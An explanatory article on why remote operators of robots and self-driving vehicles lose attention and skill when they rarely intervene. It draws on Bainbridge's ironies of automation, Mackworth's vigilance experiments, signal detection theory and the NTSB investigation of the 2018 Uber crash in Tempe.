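# Loss of attention and skill in remote robot operators who rarely intervene

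## The remote fallback operator and the ironies of automation

Delivery robots, driverless taxis and automated trucks run without human help for most of their working hours, but they cannot yet handle every situation they meet. The companies that run them therefore employ remote operators, who help the machine or take it over from a distance when its automation cannot cope. Being available for this is the operator's fallback duty. As the automation improves, operators step in less often. Someone who rarely has to intervene may stop paying attention, and may also lose the skill that intervening requires, a concern that engineers and psychologists first raised about factories and cockpits.

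Much of the work on an ordinary shift consists of small tasks. For example, a vehicle stops because its software has classed a dark patch on the road as an obstacle, and it sends a help request, which is a message asking for information, approval or control. The operator looks at the camera picture, sees that the patch is a shadow and confirms that the way is clear, and the vehicle drives on. Taking over the driving takes longer. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a sequence in which the operator waits, receives a notification, assesses the situation, sends driving commands while watching how the vehicle carries them out, brings it back to a safe state, asks it to resume driving itself, and monitors it until the two disconnect. Control centres also handle emergencies, communication and fleet management, according to *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation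 Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), so an operator can be busy all day and hardly drive at all.

A hard intervention is a rare one that needs skill or judgement beyond this routine, such as moving a taxi stuck across a junction with a fire engine behind it, or freeing a robot arm jammed against the part it was fitting. These recoveries can themselves go wrong. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes experiments in which an operator with previous experience and some preliminary training freed an industrial robot by remote control. In one of 20 manual trials, the robot collided with itself. The experimenters expected training and task-specific skill, rather than more on-screen feedback, to prevent this.

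An operator on watch monitors continuously and has to notice without prompting that a machine needs help. An operator on call waits for the machine to request help and doesn't have to monitor it between requests. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of how robot operators shift their gaze, found both arrangements in mature robot deployments. One person can also switch between the two, as the rules for road vehicles show.

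Those rules depend on the difference between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator gives information, approval or a suggested path, and the automation keeps control of the motion. In remote driving, which roboticists call teleoperation, the operator controls the motion directly. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish the two by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. Input is assistance if it goes to the stages that perceive the surroundings or plan a path, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes. An operator with a steering wheel is therefore not necessarily driving, since the software may treat a turn of the wheel only as a hint about how to read the scene. Shi and colleagues add that if an assistant clears a vehicle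 to go somewhere its automation would not have gone, the vehicle may no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the assistant, who is otherwise on call, must monitor it throughout.

Operators who rarely intervene may miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they are on watch. This is called the vigilance decrement. They may also lose trained skills during periods when they don't use them, which is called skill decay. The vigilance decrement develops over minutes and hours and skill decay over months and years, so a rest break may help with the vigilance decrement but will not help with skill decay.

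### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. The irony here is that automating a plant may enlarge the problems with human operators that its designers hoped to remove.

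"Ironies of Automation" describes two problems with designers trying to eliminate operators because they consider people unreliable. Designers make errors too, and these cause many operating problems. The operator is also left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator has to monitor the automation and, when it fails, either take over or call somebody more experienced.

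An operator needs manual skill to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, starting with the sense of how much to adjust and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced one when a failure occurs. They wait to see the effect of each action, and if it is wrong, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a plant fault or their own misjudgment. They take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but are likely to have neither.

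Intervening also requires diagnosis, which depends on two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve it well only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The second is knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has not been controlling the plant and must act at once has minimal information to act on.

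Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse task, although it looks easier. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer was installed to decide faster and on more variables than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

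She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, because they rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process as part of their daily work.

Most of this argument is reasoned from the psychology of skill rather than from new measurements, and some of the details have needed revision. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade, but that skill at cognitive and accuracy-based tasks fades faster than skill at physical ones. That would be a reason to worry less about the operator's manual control and more about his ability to diagnose problems. The general argument is still used, for example in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026),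 which applies it to people who oversee AI agents.

### Her remedies and Strauch's review

Bainbridge proposed mostly technical remedies for the problem of monitoring. She wanted alarms where someone must notice an improbable event quickly, and alarms on the alarms if necessary. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system.

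The right way to handle a takeover depends on how quickly the failure develops. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. If failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When failure develops more slowly, well-drilled manual responses can gain time, provided operators practise them often on a realistic simulator. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can usually stop and wait, but a driverless taxi that stops in a live traffic lane may create an emergency.

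Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift to maintain their skills. Where that suggestion was "laughable", she recommended simulator practice instead. Simulators cannot present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

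More than three decades later, Barry Strauch, who had taken part in several of the accident investigations he discussed, concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) that engineers and managers had still not resolved these problems. Alarms had created new ones, because operators silence those that go off falsely too often, and several sounding at once can make a fault harder to identify. Whether operators got hands-on practice depended on whether their managers valued it. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, after its pilots failed to notice that their airspeed had fallen, had discouraged even occasional manual flying. No industry-wide rule set how much manual control operators should exercise. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies tended to provide only what the regulator required. Simulator practice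 prepared people for the situations it covered, but not reliably for similar ones.

Strauch's most literal match with Bainbridge is an accident on a cruise ship, in which the second mate switched off the automated navigation system after the ship began to turn too sharply. His manual steering produced growing oscillations, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. The accident is weaker evidence of skill decay than it appears, because the captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings and left the bridge, and the mate did not know what the settings were. That would explain much of his trouble even if he had been fully practised at steering.

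Strauch also reported that accidents had become rarer in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power, and he credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal jet accident there was the one at San Francisco. Automation can therefore make a system much safer overall even if the ironies persist. A collection of accidents also cannot show how often operators take over successfully. However, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that relying on the usual remedies of training, procedures and design can worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

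### How much practice an operator gets

A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how quickly practice can disappear. Suppose 1,000 robots each run 4,000 hours a year, or 4 million robot-hours in total, and 100 operators share the hard interventions equally.

| Robot-hours per hard failure | Hard interventions a year | Operators | Practice per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 4 a year |
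| 100,000 | 40 | 100 | 1 every two and a half years |
| 100,000 | 40 | 10 | 4 a year |

A tenfold improvement in the robots removes nine-tenths of the operators' practice. Some operators will also get less practice than the average by chance. If failures arrive at random, about two-thirds of the 100 operators in the second row will have no hard interventions in a given year, compared with about 2 per cent in the first.

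Cutting the staff to 10 restores the old figure, and a company would have financial reasons to do it anyway. But staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time people, so ten operators can fill only two desks. With an average of some 460 robots running at any moment, one routine help request per robot every ten hours would bring each desk a request roughly every two and a half minutes, and more often at peak times, not counting hard interventions. Small fleets reach the limit on staff cuts sooner. A fleet of 100 of the better robots produces four hard interventions a year, but keeping a single desk open still takes five people, so each would handle fewer than one a year on average.

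Counting all hard interventions together also overstates how much practice operators get with each kind. If the 40 failures divide evenly into ten kinds, an operator on a staff of 100 meets each kind once in 25 years, and an operator on a staff of ten meets it once in two and a half years. Practice at one kind may carry over to another, but how much is an empirical question.

Practice can also lapse without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much human checking skill to maintain, knowing that unused skill will fade. In their numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. Human skill then adds so little that the organisation stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation detects 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with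 75.0 per cent if it had used the less informative checker. These figures come from chosen parameters, not from measurements of a real workforce. The model does offer an economic mechanism for Bainbridge's final irony, because good automation reduces the everyday return on the training needed for its rare failures.

### Attention and skill as separate claims

Bainbridge makes one claim about attention and another about skill, and either can be true without the other. The first is that people who watch reliable automation fail to notice when they need to intervene. This applies mainly to operators on watch, and could happen even to a superb driver an hour into a shift. The second is that people who rarely intervene do it badly when they have to. This could happen even to an on-call operator who is wide awake and answers the request within seconds.

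Two accidents in Strauch's review come close to showing loss of attention and loss of skill separately. In the 1980s a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine high over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments. But the pilots still had their handling skill, and once they understood what was happening they regained control and landed the damaged aircraft safely. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators noticed the alarms, but for more than 17 hours they mistook the rupture for a harmless break in the flow of oil. The supervisors they called in agreed, and the operators restarted the pumps twice. Their failure was in diagnosis, though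 the case does not establish whether they had lost that skill or had never fully acquired it.

Loss of attention and loss of skill also need different remedies. If a robot reliably detects when it is in difficulty and requests help, its operator doesn't have to watch it but still gets just as little practice. Simulator sessions provide practice, but they won't keep an operator alert through a quiet night.

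An operator can also respond poorly when both his attention and skill are intact. Gan and Gan distinguish an expert who has not followed the current situation from one whose competence has deteriorated. An on-call operator is like the first expert every time a request arrives, because nobody asked him to follow the vehicle beforehand. He needs time to understand the situation, which is why Bainbridge's manual operators came in early. A slow or clumsy takeover is evidence of skill decay only if the operator had that time and had once been able to do better.

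## The Mackworth clock: how detection falls during a long watch

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on attention from the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, and an observer on board watched a radar screen for the blip of a German submarine. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his experiments in 1948.

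Mackworth's "Clock Test" was a simplified radar watch. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the subject had to report the skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. By these figures, between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a signal.

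The longest watches lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Subjects still detected signals after half an hour, but less reliably, so the loss was smaller than Bainbridge's summary suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. If a control room rotated its staff every hour, each operator would therefore work at the lower level for about half the time.

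Mackworth also varied the conditions. When subjects rested for half an hour after a half-hour watch, their performance recovered fully. Others watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but Shalev reports that they improved sharply when it came. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but the warning made no difference.

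The decrement can also appear as slower responses. In one American test, 26 men and 26 women spent two hours watching a mock air traffic control display with 16 targets, and ten signals appeared in each half-hour. They took significantly longer to respond as the session went on. When an operator is supervising a moving vehicle, responding late may be as bad as not responding at all.

Some of Mackworth's result may have come from his choice of signal. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was static, such as a spot of light, detection fell only slightly, and nearly all of the fall came in the first 35 minutes or so. Detection fell further when the eye had to follow the signal, as with a jumping pointer. Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue but did not test this. He also thought researchers had presumed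 the decline more than they had established it. Few had properly measured how well their subjects could detect the signal before the watch began, and many scored detection in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when it was falling fastest.

### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher may miss a signal because he couldn't tell it from the background, or because he half-noticed something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes by counting false alarms as well as hits.

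The theory assumes that every event leaves the watcher with an impression of some strength. Signals leave stronger impressions than non-signals on average, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. The watcher reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the watcher is reluctant to report, and a negative c means that he reports readily. If H is the hit rate (the share of signals he reports) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals he wrongly reports), then

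d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99.

Suppose an operator early in a watch reports 84 per cent of the signals and 5 per cent of the non-signals. Since z(0.84) is 0.994 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.64 and c is 0.33. Later he reports 69 per cent of the signals and 2 per cent of the non-signals.

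| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.84 | 0.05 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Later in the watch | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 0.78 |
| Later, had only his sensitivity changed | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.64 | 0.33 |

The operator's hit rate has dropped by 15 percentage points, mainly because he has become more reluctant to report signals. His criterion, c, has more than doubled, while his sensitivity, d′, has barely changed. The last row shows the same reduced hit rate caused by a loss of sensitivity alone, with c unchanged. In that case, his false alarms would have risen to 13 per cent instead of falling.

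False alarms usually fall during a watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that detections often fall because watchers become more cautious about reporting signals, and that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, declines mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or the watcher has to hold a standard in memory. The caution may be reasonable. Teichner noted that experimenters generally gave subjects a short practice session in which signals came much more often than in the real test. A subject who expects many signals at first and gradually learns that there are few should demand better evidence before reporting one.

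Signal detection theory is hard to apply to tasks like Mackworth's because trained watchers make so few false alarms. In a half-hour with 12 skips, 1,788 of the clock pointer's 1,800 movements are not signals. If a subject wrongly reports one of them, z(F) is about −3.26, and if he reports two, it is about −3.06. One extra false alarm therefore changes d′ by about 0.2, more than twice the fall in the worked example. With no false alarms, d′ cannot be calculated. Teichner left these measures out of his analysis partly for this reason. The claim that sensitivity usually stays stable is therefore better supported for tasks that produce a fair number of false alarms than for the original clock.

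The distinction matters in a control room because the two kinds of miss need different remedies. A larger or louder signal helps an operator who cannot otherwise detect it. An operator who sees a pedestrian near the kerb but decides that the car has probably detected her needs different instructions about when to step in, and perhaps an employer who does not reprimand him for stopping the car unnecessarily.

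### Why detection falls

The obvious explanation is boredom, or "underload": the task demands so little that the watcher's mind wanders and he stops looking properly. Mackworth's telephone message is good evidence for this, since people whose detection improves sharply after a word of encouragement cannot have lost the ability to detect. Adams and his associates found more evidence in the 1960s, when they had people monitor 6 to 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal at any time. Detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although the watchers missed signals throughout. But other experimenters found that extra demand helped only up to a rather low level, and beyond that made performance worse. When Jerison (1963) gave observers three displays to monitor, their performance deteriorated from the first signal onward.

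Joel Warm, an American psychologist who spent more than 50 years on the subject, argued almost the opposite, that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. People report high workload after vigilance tasks. In one hour-long watch over symbols on a map, participants' distress rose by nearly one standard deviation. Warm also linked the decrement to changes in blood flow in the brain. A 1995 meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell more in harder tasks.

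Perhaps the best evidence for depletion is that the decrement tends to be steeper when more non-signals go past each minute, which gives the watcher more to inspect. This remains true when experimenters add signals to keep the proportion the same. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest briefly between one and the next. Boredom does not easily explain either result, since a busier display ought to be less boring. Depletion would also explain why Mackworth's subjects recovered after a break. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested this by interrupting a visual watch with either a complete rest or other activities, including a vigilance task using letters and digits. Rest helped most, but if monotony were the only cause, a change of task might have helped as much.

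The effect of the telephone message is hard to explain by depletion. Subjects may have been holding some effort in reserve, but if so, the decline before the message came at least partly from unwillingness to use it.

Peter Hancock, who had written with Warm on the depletion theory in 1996, argued in 2013 that the experiments themselves cause much of the decrement. He said that typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control, and that real workplaces need not do either. Two simulations of drone operation support his argument. In the first, participants detected fewer threat warnings as a 32-minute task went on. In the follow-up, participants could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and the decrement disappeared. Workers with monitoring jobs also tend to get breaks that laboratory subjects do not.

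Hancock's argument does not eliminate the problem, which was first noticed among radar observers on operational patrols. In 1996, Warm and Hancock had themselves argued that automation makes a decline in detection more likely, because it turns people who used to control things into people who watch. A remote operator watching a car drive itself has little more to do than Mackworth's subjects did, however attractive the screen is.

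The accounts are compatible, and the evidence suggests that detection falls for different reasons in different tasks. Resource depletion best fits tasks that require fast, difficult discriminations, while flagging motivation seems more important when the task is slow and easy. An employer would provide rest breaks to counter depletion, give operators more to do to counter underload, and let them act on what they see if Hancock is right. Mackworth's own data support only the rest breaks, which a company can provide without knowing which account is correct.

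Experience may protect people from the vigilance decrement. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained subjects over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task quickly and almost without effort, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. The decrement appeared only in tasks that still required deliberate attention. But detection can become automatic only if the signal is consistent enough, and a remote operator looking for whatever a delivery robot might get wrong may never have such a signal. The wartime radar observers also had extensive training, and their detection still declined.

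### Supervising automated cars and drones

Greenlee and colleagues tested a task closer to an on-watch operator's work in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated self-driving vehicle for 40 minutes, and their only task was to watch the road for hazards that the automation might miss. As the drive progressed, they detected fewer hazards, a decline the researchers called precipitous, and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

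The experiment answers one of Hancock's objections, since detection still fell even though a road scene is much richer than a blank dial. It doesn't answer his other objection, because the participants had nothing to do but watch. It also took place in a simulator, where a missed hazard hurt nobody. It is uncertain whether real danger would keep people more alert, though it did not for the radar observers, and Mackworth's imaginary danger zone made no difference either.

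Supervising several machines at once gives an operator more to do. Researchers at the University of Central Florida, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, after about an hour of training. The drones flew their routes automatically and sent back images as they passed their targets. The images waited in a list for the student to open and judge. In the easier task, students had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to decide whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, where friendly tanks differed from enemy ones only slightly in size and gun length. The software recommended an answer each time, and was right 86.7 per cent of the time for one group of students and 60 per cent for the other. Including various smaller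 jobs, students had something to attend to about twice a minute.

Accuracy on the easy task fluctuated in the first hour but mostly held steady in the second. On the tank task, the performance of students with the unreliable software stayed about the same for the first 45 minutes, worsened over the next hour, and recovered abruptly in the last 15 minutes. At the worst point, the drop from the first 15 minutes had an effect size of 1.99; researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Students with the better software declined less and also recovered. Both groups left more images unopened in the second half of the session than earlier.

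The decline started later than in Mackworth's study, which suggests that varied work with regular prompts can postpone it, and it ended in a recovery. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and the researchers thought this had prompted a final effort. If so, much of the earlier decline was due to a loss of motivation. Self-reports also suggest disengagement more than strain. Engagement with the task fell steeply, but distress did not rise, and average workload ratings were below 40 on a scale of 100.

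On the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as the session went on, even when the software was right nearly seven times in eight. The researchers suggested that evaluating the advice had become a chore, so the students began to ignore it. They did not show automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has been reliable so far. Fatigue can evidently make people underuse good automation as well as trust it too much.

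The students in the experiment judged difficult images less accurately as time went on, even though each image arrived in a list and waited for an answer, much as a help request does. An operator on call may therefore give worse answers late in a busy session, even without having to search for rare signals. However, the students were working for class credit and were not professional operators, and their task of classifying tanks differs from the work of most remote operators of taxis and delivery robots.

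### How far the clock resembles remote operation

In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) of Delft University of Technology examined how closely driving studies match the classic vigilance experiments. They listed 18 features of the classic task, drawn from highly cited work of each decade since the 1940s. These features include an isolated subject, a long watch without feedback, and rare, brief, unpredictable signals among frequent events that closely resemble them. The researchers then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list.

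In 39 of the tasks, both the event to detect and the response were part of normal driving, such as noticing that the car had drifted and steering it back. These tasks had 36 per cent of the classic features on average. The other 30 were artificial tasks used in driving studies, such as pressing a button on hearing a tone, and had 64 per cent. No driving task had more than 12 of the 18 features. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of treating driving as a classic vigilance task.

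Much of the gap between the driving and artificial tasks comes from missing information. The driving studies did not report 46 per cent of the features, compared with 13 per cent for the artificial tasks. Only 18 per cent of the driving features definitely conflicted with the classic list, fewer than the 23 per cent for the artificial tasks. Among reported features alone, the overlap is about two-thirds for driving and three-quarters for the artificial tasks. The comparison is therefore better evidence of poor reporting than of a real difference between driving and watching a clock. For example, the studies stated a signal rate for only about a fifth of the driving tasks, and without that rate readers cannot tell whether the signals were rare.

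In many of those tasks, people also steered the car themselves. Steering requires constant action and gives constant feedback. An operator who only watches the automation steer has neither, so his job resembles the clock task more than ordinary driving. The list also separates on-watch operators from on-call ones.

| Feature of the classic task | Operator on watch | Operator on call |
|---|---|---|
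| Signals are rare and unpredictable | Yes, if the machine is reliable | Unpredictable, but not always rare |
| Signals are brief | Often, as a hazard may develop in seconds | No, if the request stays on screen until answered |
| Signals resemble ordinary events | Often | No, if the request has a distinct alert |
| Many non-signals need inspecting | Yes | No |
| The watcher gets no feedback on misses | Often, as many misses have no consequence | Less so, as an unanswered request is visible |
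| The task is long and monotonous | Yes | Depends on the number of requests |

An operator on watch faces nearly all the conditions that make the clock test difficult. If he supervises several machines, he also doesn't know where the next problem will appear. People who don't know where a signal will appear tend to concentrate on the parts of a display where signals are most likely, so he may look least often at a robot that almost never fails.

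Mackworth's clock produced about 24 to 36 signals an hour, and Cabrall and colleagues counted anything up to 90 an hour as rare. An operator whose machines seldom fail might wait weeks for a signal that matters. Detection gets worse as signals become less frequent, a known problem in airport baggage screening, so the laboratory figures may understate what share of signals such an operator misses. Laboratory experiments can't measure the difference, because it would take months at that rate to collect enough signals to calculate a percentage.

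The on-call operator does not have to search uneventful video for trouble, which appears to be the part of the task that causes most of the decrement. A help request can also combine a sound with a message on the screen. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when they can both see and hear them than when they can do only one. The operator may still be bored or asleep when the request arrives, particularly on a long quiet shift, but a loud enough alert deals with that more easily than with a hazard nobody has noticed.

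The two roles can overlap briefly. The assistant described by Shi and colleagues clears a vehicle to go beyond its automation's normal limits, then monitors it until it is safely through. If that takes only a minute or two, a decrement has little time to develop, though the risk would be greater if the assistant spent a whole shift clearing one vehicle after another. The more serious weakness of on-call duty is that it relies on the vehicle to detect when it needs help. If a car misreads a situation and registers no uncertainty, it sends no request, and the operator has no reason to be looking.

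## The Uber crash in Tempe: attention lapses among test-car safety operators

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a safety operator behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over at once if it makes a mistake. This on-watch duty is demanding because the car may not detect its own errors and the operator may have only seconds to correct them. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report on the crash 20 months later. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's sensor data, video of the operator and records from her phone to trace her lapse almost second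 by second.

### The drive and the last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The operator had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the loop 73 times with the automation driving. She had to watch the road and the automation, and take control in an emergency. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

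At 9.58 pm a woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
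| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, and still predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel to the left |

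The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

The car was in motion for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and the operator spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the console. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road. Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9.16 pm. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that point. The phone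 was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB inferred what she was watching from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

The operator responded promptly to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, when the show was already streaming. The system signaled that it was about to disengage, and she took the wheel three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on. An on-call operator's job is to respond to such alerts, but she had to notice the pedestrian without one.

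Investigators found that nothing blocked the view of the pedestrian and that the streetlights lit her path well enough. The car was leaving a bend when its sensors first detected her, and even a careful driver might not have looked at that part of the road until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure may be slightly too low. It appears to come from subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from 3.9 seconds, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. At 44 mph, with the hardest braking the road allowed, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which would have left the operator about two and a half seconds before she had to be braking fully.

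### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would also have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact.

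Uber's own system was weaker in an emergency. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, it waited one second before acting, without alerting the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the software then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such cases. Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that a failure which develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

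Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside her and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB objected that the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first of her duties, and that a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

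By a rough calculation, a second operator might have cut the time when nobody was watching the road from 34 per cent to about 12 per cent, assuming each operator looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The benefit could be smaller, because the same dull stretch of road may bore both operators at once, or larger, because an operator is less likely to watch television beside a colleague.

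Uber's cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and generally only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators this way breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

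Her training had lasted three weeks. Trainees practised emergency manoeuvres on a closed course, where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They also learned the automation's limitations and how to hold their hands and feet ready, which Uber said would promote vigilance. The NTSB's account of the training does not mention any teaching about automation complacency. The board concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective countermeasures.

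### Misconduct or a predictable lapse

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automation because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip" by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' complacency about the automation, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who had methamphetamine in her blood, for crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of testing.

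The board ruled out fatigue, lack of driving experience and lack of knowledge of the automation. By the time the operator looked up, even an excellent driver could not have stopped. The crash therefore provides evidence about attention but almost none about loss of skill.

There is a good case for calling the operator's lapse individual misconduct. Uber prohibited phones, explained the rule in the first week of training and dismissed people for using one at the wheel. The operator began streaming the show before the car reached a public road, so fatigue from a long watch cannot have led her to it. Her longest look away came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. The vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured would not explain either fact.

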